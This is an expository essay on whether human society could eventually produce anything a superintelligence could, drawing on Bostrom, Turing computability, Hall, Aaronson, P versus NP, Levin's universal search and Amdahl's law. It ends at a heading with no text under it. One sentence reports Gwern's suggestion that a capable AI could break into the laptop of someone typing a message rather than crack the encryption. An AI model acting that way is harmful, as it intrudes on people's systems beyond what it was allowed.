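# Could human society, given enough time, produce anything a superintelligence could?

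## The question and its terms

Superintelligence usually means a system that greatly outperforms the best human minds in nearly all intellectual fields. Nobody has yet shown such a system, though several machines already surpass people in particular fields. Writers disagree about how a superintelligence would differ from the society around it. Some hold that it would only be faster, and that human science, firms and markets could produce anything the machine could write down if they had long enough. Others reply that people would never reach some results however long they worked, or would reach them without being able to tell that they were right, or would reach them too late.

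Suppose a machine works for one day and prints a correct forty-page proof of a statement that mathematicians have tried and failed to settle. Could the world's mathematicians have reached that proof in 500 years without the machine? The answer depends on what we mean by "mathematicians" and "could have reached", each of which has several readings.

A proof suits the question because it is a describable output, an intellectual product that someone can write as a finite text. Programs, blueprints, theories and plans are also describable outputs. The question excludes things that cannot be written this way, such as a violinist's touch.

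### Three forms of superintelligence

The definition above follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set much of the vocabulary of the subject. Bostrom compares the machine with an individual human mind, but for the proof the comparison is with a whole profession that has journals, students, computers and five centuries to work. As one commenter remarks under *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on the relevant chapter of the book, present-day humanity as a whole is already superintelligent compared with any single person. So a machine might meet Bostrom's definition and have no advantage over the profession except finishing sooner, though its advantage might also be much greater.

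In an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that defining superintelligence, like defining a perpetual motion machine, doesn't show that such a thing could physically exist. Aaronson answered that he basically calls a notion "coherent" if people could recognise an instance of it on seeing one. That weaker standard is enough for the question about the proof, which is whether, if a machine printed it, people could have reached it too.

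Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a human brain copied into software. At 10,000 times human speed, it would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about AI risk, derives the figure of 10,000 from hardware speeds. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, the machine could still think 10,000 times faster. This estimate covers only what the hardware permits, not how to build a mind that would run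 on it.

A mathematician working on the proof at 10,000 times normal speed would get about 27 years of thought out of the machine's single day. Fitting 500 years into that day would require a speed of about 180,000 times normal. But Bostrom warns that a human-like mind might not last thousands of subjective years without going mad or falling into a rut, and that a mind with a fixed memory must eventually forget one thing for each new thing it learns. A profession is less exposed to these problems because it replaces its members and keeps libraries.

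A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any present system, including organisations. As an example, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at the same time. Collectives do best on problems that split into parts that different people can solve in parallel and check separately. They are poorly suited to looking up a single fact. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would finish only a bit sooner than one.

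The third form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in the ordinary sense. Nobody has met a mind well above the top of the human range, so Bostrom can describe it only by comparison. Elephants and chimpanzees plan poorly and lack complex language. He argues that slowness or small numbers do not fully explain this, because elephant brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains, and ants live in large, orderly societies. He also points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise a simple tune yet function normally in most other respects. Particular talents seem to depend on particular neural circuits, so there may be talents that no human has because no human has the circuits for them.

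*Superintelligence 5* illustrates the distinction with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. One commenter there proposes a way to tell speed from quality. As engineers raise a system's speed, the time it needs for each fixed task shrinks smoothly, whereas raising its quality may cut the time for certain tasks suddenly, because a better method has replaced the old one. Another commenter thinks the two are hard to tell apart in practice, since a search method that runs through possible designs or theorems ten times faster could look just like better judgement to someone who sees only the results.

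### Reach, and whose thinking counts

A system's direct reach is what it can do with its present abilities. Its indirect reach also includes whatever it can do after first building other systems or abilities. Bostrom claims that the three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, since any of them could in time develop the technology to create the other two. Their direct reach differs. Speed helps most with long sequences of dependent steps, and numbers help most when work can be divided or requires many kinds of expertise. He loosely ranks quality highest but declines to put the three in a fixed order, because so much depends on how fast the fast mind is and how much smarter the smart one is.

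Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if people will one day manage to build a superintelligence. This threatens to make the question about the proof trivial. Within their 500 years, the mathematicians or some engineers could build the machine, and the machine could print the proof. If its work counts as theirs, then they could have produced the proof, and by the same reasoning anything else that a machine of human origin will ever print. But this answer follows from the mere assumption that people can build the machine, so it tells us nothing about what human thinking can do.

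The question is meaningful only if we specify whose thinking counts. The unaided human baseline consists of human institutions with ordinary tools and computers, but without AI that does the thinking for them. Mathematicians at this baseline may use a calculator, a computer algebra system, or a proof checker, which is a program that confirms mechanically that each line of a proof follows from earlier lines. They may have a computer check a million cases that they have specified, but they may not ask a program which idea to try next. People will disagree about borderline examples, such as a search program good enough to pick promising cases itself. The baseline excludes re-engineered brains for the same reason it excludes AI, which is that people would first have to build a new ability. It includes new journals, better schools and larger universities, so it is somewhat more generous than the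 direct reach of humanity as it stands today.

Some arguments about human powers are about a person with only pen and paper. This baseline is stricter than a society with computers, and the difference can determine whether a result counts as within human reach. If a proof depends on ten billion small checks, a person making one check a second without sleep needs more than 300 years, while an ordinary computer making a million a second needs about three hours.

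### What "could produce" means

"Could produce" has at least three meanings. The weakest is writing the text down by chance or by listing every possible text. Forty pages hold about 100,000 characters, and with a hundred different characters to choose from, the number of possible texts of that length is a 1 followed by 200,000 zeros. A clerk who wrote them all out would eventually write the proof, along with every flawed proof of the same length, without doing any mathematics.

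A more demanding meaning is carrying out a procedure that someone else supplies. Suppose the machine's designers hand over its program, and a roomful of clerks executes it line by line in pencil, however long it takes. If they make no mistakes, the clerks arrive at the proof, this time by a reliable method, without needing to know what a theorem is. A comment under *Superintelligence 5* distinguishes an agent who could do any intellectual task by carrying out the right procedure from an agent who can work out which procedure to carry out. Another commenter imagines a monkey with an impossibly fast general-purpose computer, which knows that it wants bananas but has no idea how to use the computer to get them.

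Society could also produce the proof by research. In this sense, mathematicians choose what to try, drop what fails, invent the concepts they lack, and arrive at the proof without anyone giving them its text or a procedure for producing it. People who ask whether society could match a superintelligence usually mean this, and it is the only meaning that makes the example hard. Given unlimited time, the clerk with his list will reach every proof there is, and the clerks with the program will reach every proof the machine can print, but whether the researchers find a proof depends on the proof and on them. No one can test this after the machine's proof is published, because mathematicians will read it and the 500 years without it will never happen.

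### Four ways to differ in kind

Someone who calls the machine's work different in kind from human work may mean any of four things.

A superintelligence and human society differ in reach if the superintelligence could produce something that human institutions could not produce in any length of time. A proof, for example, would be out of human reach if it rested on an idea that no mathematician, at any date, could form. Similarly, a man who cannot tell red from green, working alone, could not sort a heap of unlabelled yarn that differs only in those colours, however long he took. A colour meter would help him, so a claim about a difference in reach has to specify what help the baseline includes.

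A difference in the resources needed is milder in theory, because people could produce the output if they had enough workers, materials and time, but they never will. Anyone who can count knows how to count the grains of sand on a beach, but nobody will ever finish. A proof that would take the whole profession ten million years is in the same category. Much disagreement comes from this case, because the two sides can accept all the same facts. One side can correctly say that the machine was merely faster, and the other can correctly say that no human society was ever going to have the proof.

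A difference in recognition means that people could write the output down but could not tell that it is right. Someone who has forgotten their phone's four-digit code and left the phone at home can write out all 10,000 possible codes, but has no way to test which one is right. This is less of a problem for proofs, at least when mathematicians write them in a form that a proof checker accepts. It is a much bigger problem for a fifty-year economic plan, because no program can verify that the plan will work.

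The last difference is one of understanding. People could write the output down and confirm it, but no person or group could grasp why it is right. Bakers raised bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive, and each loaf confirmed the method. Their ignorance was temporary, so the example is only partial. In a true difference in understanding, no later science could explain why the output is right. In the case of the proof, the checker would pass every line, but mathematicians would never find the idea that makes the result unsurprising.

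Some outputs are also time-bound, meaning they count only if they arrive by a deadline. A flawless forecast of Tuesday's weather is useless as a forecast if it is finished on Wednesday. Moves in a contest have deadlines too, but the proof does not, since it is as valid after 500 years as after a day. Allowing unlimited time for a time-bound output changes the task, because the deadline was part of it.

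### Who has cared about the answer

The question matters to people who worry about AI risk, though some of their arguments don't require AI to produce anything beyond human reach. *If Anyone Builds It* treats the 10,000-fold speed advantage as a starting point, before any improvement in the quality of thought, and holds that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage over people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and intellectual development into years or months. It concludes that people should prepare for a wide range of challenges and opportunities, not only for the problem of aligning AI with human aims. How far anyone can prepare depends partly on whether AI would only speed up science or also produce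 things that humans never could. People can try to list in advance what a few more decades of ordinary science would bring, but their list will leave out anything beyond human reach.

Others care because the answer bears on what human minds are. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer, asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would arrive at any human insight. Bostrom thinks there are probably intellectual problems that no number of unenhanced humans could solve. He concedes that he cannot say clearly which ones, perhaps because people aren't intelligent enough to describe them. Those on the other side start from the theory of computation. Among them, Hall (2007) holds in *Self-improving AI* that a difference in speed between two general-purpose computers implies no difference in "ultimate function".

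## The argument from computability: people can carry out any computation

Hall's claim that speed makes no difference to "ultimate function" rests on a short argument from the theory of computation:

1. A superintelligence would be a physical computer running a program.
2. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could compute whatever that physical computer computes.
3. A person with paper, a pencil, written rules and enough patience can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.
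4. Therefore people can produce any describable output that a superintelligence can produce.

If the argument is sound, a superintelligence and human society do not differ in reach, though they might still differ enormously in cost.

### Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations by rote, and thousands of people did this for a living in business, government and research. The British mathematician Alan Turing tried to describe exactly what such a person does by imagining a machine with a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next.

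The table for adding one to a binary number is tiny. The machine starts at the rightmost digit and moves left, changing each 1 to a 0, until it finds a 0 or a blank, where it writes 1 and stops. It turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve) by changing the last two digits to 0s and the next one to a 1. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine from its own tape and then behaves as that machine would. Almost every modern computer likewise stores its program in memory with its data.

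According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), logicians call a method "effective" if it has a finite number of exact instructions and gives the result in a finite number of steps when followed without mistakes. A person must also be able to carry it out with only paper and pencil, without needing insight or ingenuity. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently proposed that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method, a claim now called the Church-Turing thesis. Turing thought that all the arguments for the thesis ultimately appealed to intuition, although some later logicians believe they can prove it. The best evidence for it is that people who tried to define mechanical calculation in very different ways kept arriving at the same class of functions.

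The thesis holds that machines can do whatever people do by rote, but the argument above depends on the converse, that people can do whatever machines do. The converse is easier to establish. A Turing machine's table is a list of exact instructions, and anyone who can read a symbol and look up a rule can follow it. The premise about the patient person is therefore secure, as long as we assume that the person never gets bored, dies or runs out of paper.

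The premise about physical computers is less secure. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the philosopher Jack Copeland complains that many writers credit Turing with proving that his universal machine can simulate any machine. Turing proved only that it can simulate any Turing machine. The claim that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system came later. The physicist David Deutsch stated it in 1985, and people now often call it the physical Church-Turing thesis. It is a conjecture about the laws of nature, and some researchers assume it. For example, Wolpert (2024) assumes it in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* to connect computer science with physics.

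Copeland gives an example of what could disprove the claim that no machine can compute more than a Turing machine can. The example is a machine that takes one minute over its first step, half a minute over the second, a quarter of a minute over the third, and so on. It completes infinitely many steps within two minutes, and it could answer questions that no Turing machine can. Nobody has built such a machine, and it is an open question whether physics permits anything that exceeds Turing's limit. Today's AI systems run on ordinary digital chips, which engineers design to follow the kind of rules a Turing machine can follow.

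A quantum computer is a less exotic case. A clerk with a pencil can't put a digit into a superposition, so a quantum computer's steps illustrate the claim in the title of *Not All Computational Methods Are Effective Methods*. But the clerk can use ordinary arithmetic to work out what the quantum computer might print and with what probability. This would take far more steps, but the argument requires only that there is some way to reach the same output. Efficiency is the subject of a separate "extended" thesis, which quantum computers would violate according to the wiki page *Church-Turing thesis*.

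### Hall's graph and Aaronson's ceiling

J. Storrs Hall applied this reasoning to science as a whole in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, an essay about whether AIs would be smarter or just faster. He responds to people who say that a pack of dogs would never invent the theory of relativity however long they tried, and that we are the dogs compared with future AI. Hall thinks they confuse IQ with the knowledge and sophistication of the scientific community. IQ stays fairly stable over a person's life and has probably not risen among scientists since Galileo's day, while the community's knowledge and sophistication grow because each better instrument or modelling tool improves the work of many scientists. Hall expects a self-improving AI to improve the way science does, so it would look a lot like the scientific community but run faster.

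He accepts that a mind may need some minimum level of intelligence to take part. The mathematician John von Neumann believed that a machine had to reach a critical level of complexity before it could build machines more complex than itself, and that below this level it could build only simpler ones. If minds have a similar threshold, dogs could be below it and people already above it, in which case we could not infer anything about our own prospects from the comparison with dogs.

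According to Hall, anyone who disagrees has to believe in an intelligence that runs on a computer and started as a program humans wrote, yet could not be simulated by any arrangement of intelligent humans, however fast they ran. He thinks this is absurd, since the scientific community can simulate a Turing machine. He concludes that adding AI would change only the dates on a graph of how knowledge would grow in a purely human future. He makes one exception, which is that a future in which people understand AI could differ from one in which they don't, because learning how to build a formal system with common sense might greatly improve companies and governments.

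Hall's example is a brain made of 100,000 high-end human equivalents, each running 100 times faster than a biological human. In one year it would do ten million person-years of thinking. Hall says it would understand nothing that those humans couldn't have understood given enough centuries. That is plausible, but only because he has built the machine out of human minds. The example covers speed and collective superintelligence but leaves out quality superintelligence, which is the disputed form. To include quality, he has to rely on simulation, and scientists could execute an AI's program line by line without understanding anything they wrote down. They would have the AI's results on paper, but not the knowledge that Hall's graph is supposed to show.

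Aaronson also rejects the comparison with dogs, in *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post about the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He starts with finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states and no tape. A finite automaton can tell whether a row of coins shows an even number of heads. It cannot check whether the brackets balance in texts of every length, because it would have to count the open brackets, and enough of them will exhaust its states. A Turing machine can do this easily by keeping the count on its tape. Aaronson says computer scientists know that no further type of machine is as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata. Computational power has a ceiling, and above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other one, though some do it more slowly.

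He concludes that people could still follow a history made by minds running ten thousand times faster than ours, but only "in extreme slow motion". Following one year of events would take them ten thousand years.

But a limit on what machines can compute doesn't determine how good their programs are. The same laptop can run a chess program that loses to children and another that beats the world champion, and neither program goes beyond Turing's limit. If the weak program never considers giving up a piece, extra time will not help it find a winning sacrifice. Two minds might differ in the same way, even though each could simulate the other with enough paper. Aaronson's argument rules out a mind that exceeds ours the way Turing machines exceed finite automata, but not Bostrom's quality superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5* describes as doing intellectual tasks that humans can't do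 "in practice".

### The list of all texts

The same conclusion also follows without any assumptions about physics. Suppose the clerk who writes out every possible text starts with the shortest and puts texts of the same length in alphabetical order. Every finite text then has a place in his list, including any that a superintelligence could write.

This argument is valid, but it proves very little, because the clerk has no way of knowing which text he wants, and all the mathematical difficulty lies in picking it out. Somebody could tell him the position of the forty-page proof, but that position is a number about 200,000 digits long, or two digits for every character of the proof. The number is just the proof in another notation, so whoever supplies it has dictated the proof.

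Computability is a similarly weak test when we apply it to a single output. For any finite text, there is a trivial program that contains the text and prints it, even if the text came from a machine that exceeds Turing's limit. Computability is a restriction only when one method has to answer infinitely many questions correctly. So some Turing machine could print the superintelligence's proof, but we can't infer from this who could find the program.

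### Bostrom's genius dogs

To simulate a superintelligence, people first need its program. In *Genius dogs*, a message to an internet mailing list, Bostrom (1997) took the idea of simulation further than Hall did. He asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if sped up enough, and whether a dog's would.

In the human's case, he gives roughly the argument above and concludes that a person who ran the right program fast enough would be a superintelligence. Bostrom guessed that the program might be simple enough to memorise, perhaps a few facts about the structure of a neural network and a simple learning rule. If it were too complex to memorise, someone would have to provide it on the scrap paper.

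Bostrom then describes how to do the same with dogs. A trainer teaches twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as the input and the push of a paw as the output. Engineers copy the dogs' brains into a planet-sized computer, where the virtual dogs run back and forth along a virtual tape that has the instructions written on one side. Bored dogs make mistakes, but they won't all get bored at once, so the majority answer counts as the output, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. The tape holds a general intelligence algorithm or a simulation of a human genius's brain, so the dog house as a whole performs what Bostrom calls "amazing feats of genius".

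The recipe seems to work as well for poodles as the original argument does for people. If the tape held a simulation of Einstein's brain from 1905 onwards, the dogs would eventually produce the general theory of relativity. But nobody would say that they had discovered it, or that dogs could have discovered it given enough time. They would only be following steps, which a set of levers could do just as well. The same is true of scientists who execute a superintelligence's program. The argument from computability is about what a system can execute, and a system can execute a program that it could never have discovered.

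Executing such a program would also break the terms of the unaided human baseline, because people who carry out an AI's computations with pencil and paper are still running an AI.

### Observations, paper and mistakes

The clerks may have the superintelligence's program but lack its data. A superintelligence with a thermometer in the ocean could print the temperature of the water there at noon last Tuesday. The clerks couldn't work this out from the program, because the reading came from outside it. If nobody else measured the water, people will never recover the exact figure. This advantage doesn't depend on intelligence, since a cheap recording device would have it over any physicist. A fair comparison therefore has to give both sides the same observations, or at least the chance to make them.

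Bostrom's idea that the program might be simple enough to memorise has the same problem. A learning rule doesn't contain what a system learns by applying it. Someone who memorised the rule would still have to supply the experience the system needs to become a genius, and if the AI learned by running experiments, the clerks would have to run them too.

Turing's tape is unlimited and real paper is not, but a superintelligence is finite too, so people would need only a finite amount of paper to carry out its computations. A program with a trillion stored numbers, each five digits long, would fill two billion pages. At five grams a sheet, that is 10,000 tonnes of paper, a tiny fraction of the world's annual production. But if a machine used a large share of all accessible matter as memory, there might not be enough matter to copy it on paper, which needs far more matter per digit than a chip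 does. Bostrom explicitly sets this possibility aside.

Human clerks make mistakes, and one wrong digit can ruin a long calculation. Bostrom's majority vote corrects most of these mistakes. If 21 clerks each perform every step, and each gets one step in twenty wrong independently of the others, the majority will be wrong only about once in a billion steps. Adding clerks makes such errors rarer still. Voting does not help if the clerks have all misread the same rule, so the organisers would also have to test the instructions on problems with known answers.

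### Questions that no program settles

Some problems are beyond every Turing machine. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to write a single program that can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose H were such a program. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H's answer is that it stops, and stops if H's answer is that it runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

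These limits also apply to a superintelligence if it is a Turing-computable system, so they give it no advantage over people. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that people are not bound by them, because human mathematical insight goes beyond any computation. Bostrom assumes, as he must, that Penrose is wrong, because his dogs could not simulate a human genius whose brain did something uncomputable. The argument that people can match a computer doesn't need this assumption, because if Penrose were right, people could still follow the computer's rules with a pencil and would also have an ability it lacked. Turing (1950) had already considered objections of this kind in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, and replied that the limits on machines do not show that the human intellect is free of similar ones.

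Human society and a superintelligence can still differ in what they work out within the limits they share. The halting problem means that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it stops. But people often prove that a particular program stops, and a superintelligence might do this for many programs where we have failed.

### People can write programs

Defenders of the argument have a good reply to the poodle example. Dogs could execute a genius's program without discovering it, but this doesn't show that people are in the same position, because people, unlike dogs, can write instructions themselves. Turing invented the universal machine without a higher intelligence to give him the idea, and programmers have written chess programs that play far better than the programmers themselves.

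We can make this reply precise for formal proofs. Mathematicians can list all texts in order of length and run each one through a proof checker until it accepts a proof of the statement they want. They can do this without being given the proof, its position in the list or the superintelligence's program, because the search needs only axioms, rules of logic and a checker, all of which people devised without AI. If the machine's forty-page proof starts from axioms that mathematicians accept, the search will eventually find it or another proof of the same statement. So with unlimited time and paper, mathematicians and the machine can prove the same statements from those axioms. The next section discusses how long the search would take.

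If the statement has no proof, this guarantee doesn't apply, and the search may go on forever. Church and Turing showed that no effective method can tell, for every formula of standard first-order logic, whether it has a proof. So after a billion years without success, the mathematicians would have no general way to tell whether the proof was still ahead of them or didn't exist. Someone who has seen the machine's printout knows that the search will end, but mathematicians at the unaided baseline do not.

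People could also try a more ambitious search, through programs instead of proofs. They would run the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, so that a program that never stops wouldn't block the rest. In time they would run every program, including the superintelligence's, and the results would include every finite text it could print from data they also have. But they wouldn't know which program was the superintelligence's, so they could produce the same texts without being able to tell which were correct. They could pick out the correct proofs with the checker, but they would have to test theories of physics by experiment, and many false theories would pass any finite number of tests.

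When people say that humans can write programs, though, they usually mean that a person can notice that a method keeps failing, work out why, and invent a better one, not that humans can try every program. No dog could have written Bostrom's recipe. If this human ability has no limit, as Deutsch believes when he calls people "universal explainers", the comparison with dogs fails completely. But that is a claim about how people come up with ideas, and it doesn't follow from the theory of computation, which covers only what happens once a program has been written.

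## How long "enough time" is: finding an answer compared with checking it

A search through every text or every program would eventually succeed, but so far we have not estimated how long it would take. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that philosophers need such estimates as much as engineers do. The difference between ten seconds and twenty matters little to philosophy, but complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computations need, usually deals with differences so large that he thinks we have to treat them as qualitative too. One of his examples is the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

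### Three estimates

The clerk's list of all possible texts is far too long to write out, even if each text has only 1,000 characters, less than half a page, and uses only 26 letters and a space. There are 27^1000 such texts, or about 10^1431 (a 1 followed by 1,431 zeros). The visible universe contains about 10^80 atoms. If every atom had written a billion billion texts a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered about one part in 10^1315 of the list.

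Running a program that somebody else has found is a different matter. Suppose the clerks receive a language model, an AI system that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and have to run it by hand. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- The model uses 10^11 stored numbers, its "active parameters", to produce each token.
- Each of these numbers requires one multiplication and one addition per token.
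- All 8 billion people on Earth take part, and each does one operation every ten seconds, without sleep or mistakes.
- The work divides perfectly among them, and passing results around takes no time.

Each token then requires 2 × 10^11 operations. Together the clerks do 8 × 10^8 operations a second, so they need 250 seconds for one token and about 290 days for 100,000. At four characters per token, 100,000 tokens are enough for the forty-page proof and three times as much rough work. If each operation took a minute instead of ten seconds, the clerks would need just under five years.

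But engineers first had to find the 10^11 numbers by training the model, which means adjusting the numbers little by little until the model predicts existing text well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that the company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train its model Grok 4. The same 8 billion clerks would need about 20 billion years to do that many, which is longer than the universe has existed. Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 figures are very uncertain because they rest largely on vague public statements from xAI. But even if the true number were ten times smaller, the clerks would need 2 billion years.

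So people may have enough computing power to run a program but never enough to find it. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with a similar idea, that there might be an efficient program that converses as well as a person but would take an astronomical amount of computation to find. A computer could then easily simulate a human brain, but perhaps not with any program that people could ever write.

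The figure of 20 billion years assumes that clerks carry out one particular training method with pencils. A better method would take less time, and computers are far faster than clerks. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours of high-end chip time, spread over many chips, and cost $490 million. A society with ordinary computers could therefore do a calculation of this size, if it knew which calculation to do.

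### P and NP

Complexity theorists study how fast the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. They call a method efficient if that number grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2^n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers the way children learn at school takes about n² steps, while trying every setting of n on-off switches takes 2^n. For n = 100, a computer that does a billion steps a second would take a hundred-thousandth of a second to do the multiplication and 40 trillion years to try every switch setting.

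This division is crude. A method that takes n^10,000 steps counts as efficient but is useless, while one that takes 1.00000001^n steps counts as inefficient but is fast for any ordinary n. Theorists keep it because, in their experience, polynomial methods are usually practical and exponential ones usually aren't.

P is, roughly, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is very hard. Sudoku on grids of any size is in NP, because anyone can verify a completed grid by checking its rows, columns and boxes. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most theorists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

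The search for the forty-page proof is a problem of this kind. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to von Neumann about deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can try every string of that length, but with 1,000 binary symbols there are 2^1000 strings, and Aaronson notes that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before any computer gets through them. Gödel pointed out that a much better method might exist. He wrote that if a machine needed only about n or n² steps, it could completely replace the mathematician's thinking on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

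Gödel's problem is now known to be NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. If such a method exists and is fast in practice, mathematicians who had it could find the forty-page proof with ordinary computers, and a superintelligence would have little to add in this area. Mathematicians would still have to discover the method, though, and a superintelligence might discover it first.

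If P and NP differ, no method is efficient on every problem in NP, and this applies to a superintelligence running on an ordinary computer as much as to us. Quantum computers probably wouldn't change this. The best general quantum search takes about the square root of the usual number of steps, so searching the 10^1431 texts would still take about 10^715 steps. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, argue that settling open mathematical questions will stay hard for computers for essentially the same reason it is hard for people. They wrote before the AI results in mathematics of 2025 and 2026, but their argument from complexity doesn't depend on how good any particular system is.

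Even when neither people nor a machine can solve a problem exactly, one can be far better at it than the other. In an online debate with the essayist Gwern, lazygraduatestudent, a commenter who studies complexity theory, guessed that a quantum computer made from the entire galaxy might not be able to work out the exact result of a random Go position before the universe ends. But a machine can beat people at Go without knowing the exact result, since people can't work it out either. Gwern replied that a capable system can often avoid a hard problem by changing it. For example, it may be unable to guess the key to an encrypted message, but it could break into the laptop where somebody is typing the message.

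### Hard in general, easy in particular

A proof that P and NP differ would show that every method is slow on some problems, but any single problem might still have a method that solves it quickly. For example, if 1,001 pigeons fly into 1,000 holes, at least two must share a hole, which people see immediately by comparing the two numbers. Aaronson describes how a standard solver, given the same puzzle as a logical formula, tries one arrangement of pigeons after another, taking a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Theorists have proved that large classes of algorithms cannot avoid this exponential growth.

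The solver and the person are answering the same question, but the solver would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. More speed would barely help it, because it lacks the idea of counting. A quality superintelligence might have a similar advantage over us on problems where mathematicians can see no alternative to searching. Complexity theory doesn't rule this out, but it also gives no reason to think such a shortcut exists for any particular problem that mathematicians have so far failed to solve.

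### Levin's universal search

People who don't have the shortcut could look for it systematically. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, the computer scientist Leonid Levin recalls why he published a method for this, now known as universal search. He was in trouble with the Soviet authorities in 1972, and friends advised him to publish everything he had while he still could.

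*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a searcher that runs all programs in parallel and gives each program that is l binary digits long a fraction 1/2^l of the computing time. The searcher checks each answer a program produces and stops at the first correct one. If some program of length l needs time t to find a correct answer and have it checked, the whole search takes at most 2^l × t, because that program gets 1/2^l of the computing time.

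*Universal Search* (2003), a blog post, describes a method for factoring, which means finding the whole numbers that divide a given number. The computer spends half its time on the first program in a list of all programs, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on. If the best factoring program is number i on the list, the search takes at most 2^i times as long as that program would, however large the number to be factored. So anyone can write down a factoring method today that is slower by only a constant multiple than the best one any human or machine will ever discover.

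The problem with universal search is its constant factor, which grows exponentially with the length of the program it has to find. If a program of 50 binary digits, about as long as a six-letter word, finds the answer in one second, universal search may need 36 million years. For a program of 10,000 characters, the factor has about 24,000 digits. For a superintelligence consisting of 10^11 numbers of 16 binary digits each, it would have about 480 billion digits.

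Hutter found a method that avoids the huge factor. On large enough inputs, it is about five times slower than the fastest algorithm that provably solves the problem, provided that a good bound on that algorithm's running time is quick to compute. The method also has a startup time that is the same for every input but grows exponentially with the length of the proof that the algorithm works. He admits that the constants are "tremendous". Neither his method nor Levin's could find a good fifty-year economic plan, because his needs a precise definition of the problem and Levin's needs a quick way to check answers.

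For problems whose answers can be checked quickly, no program can beat a patient person running universal search by more than a constant factor, however large the problems become. This supports a very strong version of the claim that a superintelligence would only be faster, but the constant could be anything from ten to a number with billions of digits.

Levin doubts that the constant has to be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem and designed nuclear weapons, so he thinks we must have a built-in way of guessing that is efficient and fairly universal. Every unnecessary binary digit in how a mind expresses its ideas doubles the search time, and he suspects that our brains waste few digits, though he calls this "just a feeling". His evidence is the problems people have solved. If there are ideas that our brains can express only with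 200 wasted digits, the problems that depend on them are still unsolved, and we can't distinguish them from problems that are hard for any mind.

### Why more people cannot always replace more time

A society can only partly make up for slow thinking by using more people, because some steps in a job have to wait for earlier ones, however many workers are available. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out this limit for computers in 1967. If the steps that have to wait make up a share s of the work, and N workers divide the rest equally, Amdahl's law says that they finish 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one worker would.

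Suppose 5% of a job is serial in this sense. Ten workers finish it about 7 times as fast as one, a hundred about 17 times as fast, and a thousand about 19.6 times as fast. No number of workers can finish it more than 20 times as fast. If a proof would take one mathematician 10,000 years, and 5% of the work is serial, the profession will need at least 500 years however many people join it. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster would finish those serial steps in about 18 days.

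The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much of the work of finding an undiscovered proof must be done in sequence. That share also depends on the method, and a new approach might be much easier to divide into parts than the old one.

The work of running a language model by hand doesn't divide perfectly, although the 290-day estimate assumed it did. The model passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer needs the results of the one before, and the model can't start on a token until it has finished the previous one. Suppose there are 100 layers with four stages each, and every result in a stage is the sum of 10,000 products. With enough clerks, all the multiplications in a stage take ten seconds. Adding 10,000 numbers in pairs takes 14 rounds, or another 140 seconds, and extra clerks can't shorten this.

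A stage therefore takes 150 seconds, a token takes almost 17 hours, and the 100,000 tokens take 190 years instead of 290 days. Each stage has only about 250 million multiplications, so most of the 8 billion clerks would have nothing to do, and doubling the world's population wouldn't speed up the work. The clerks would still finish within the 500 years we allowed for the proof.

### How a weak checker can test a strong prover

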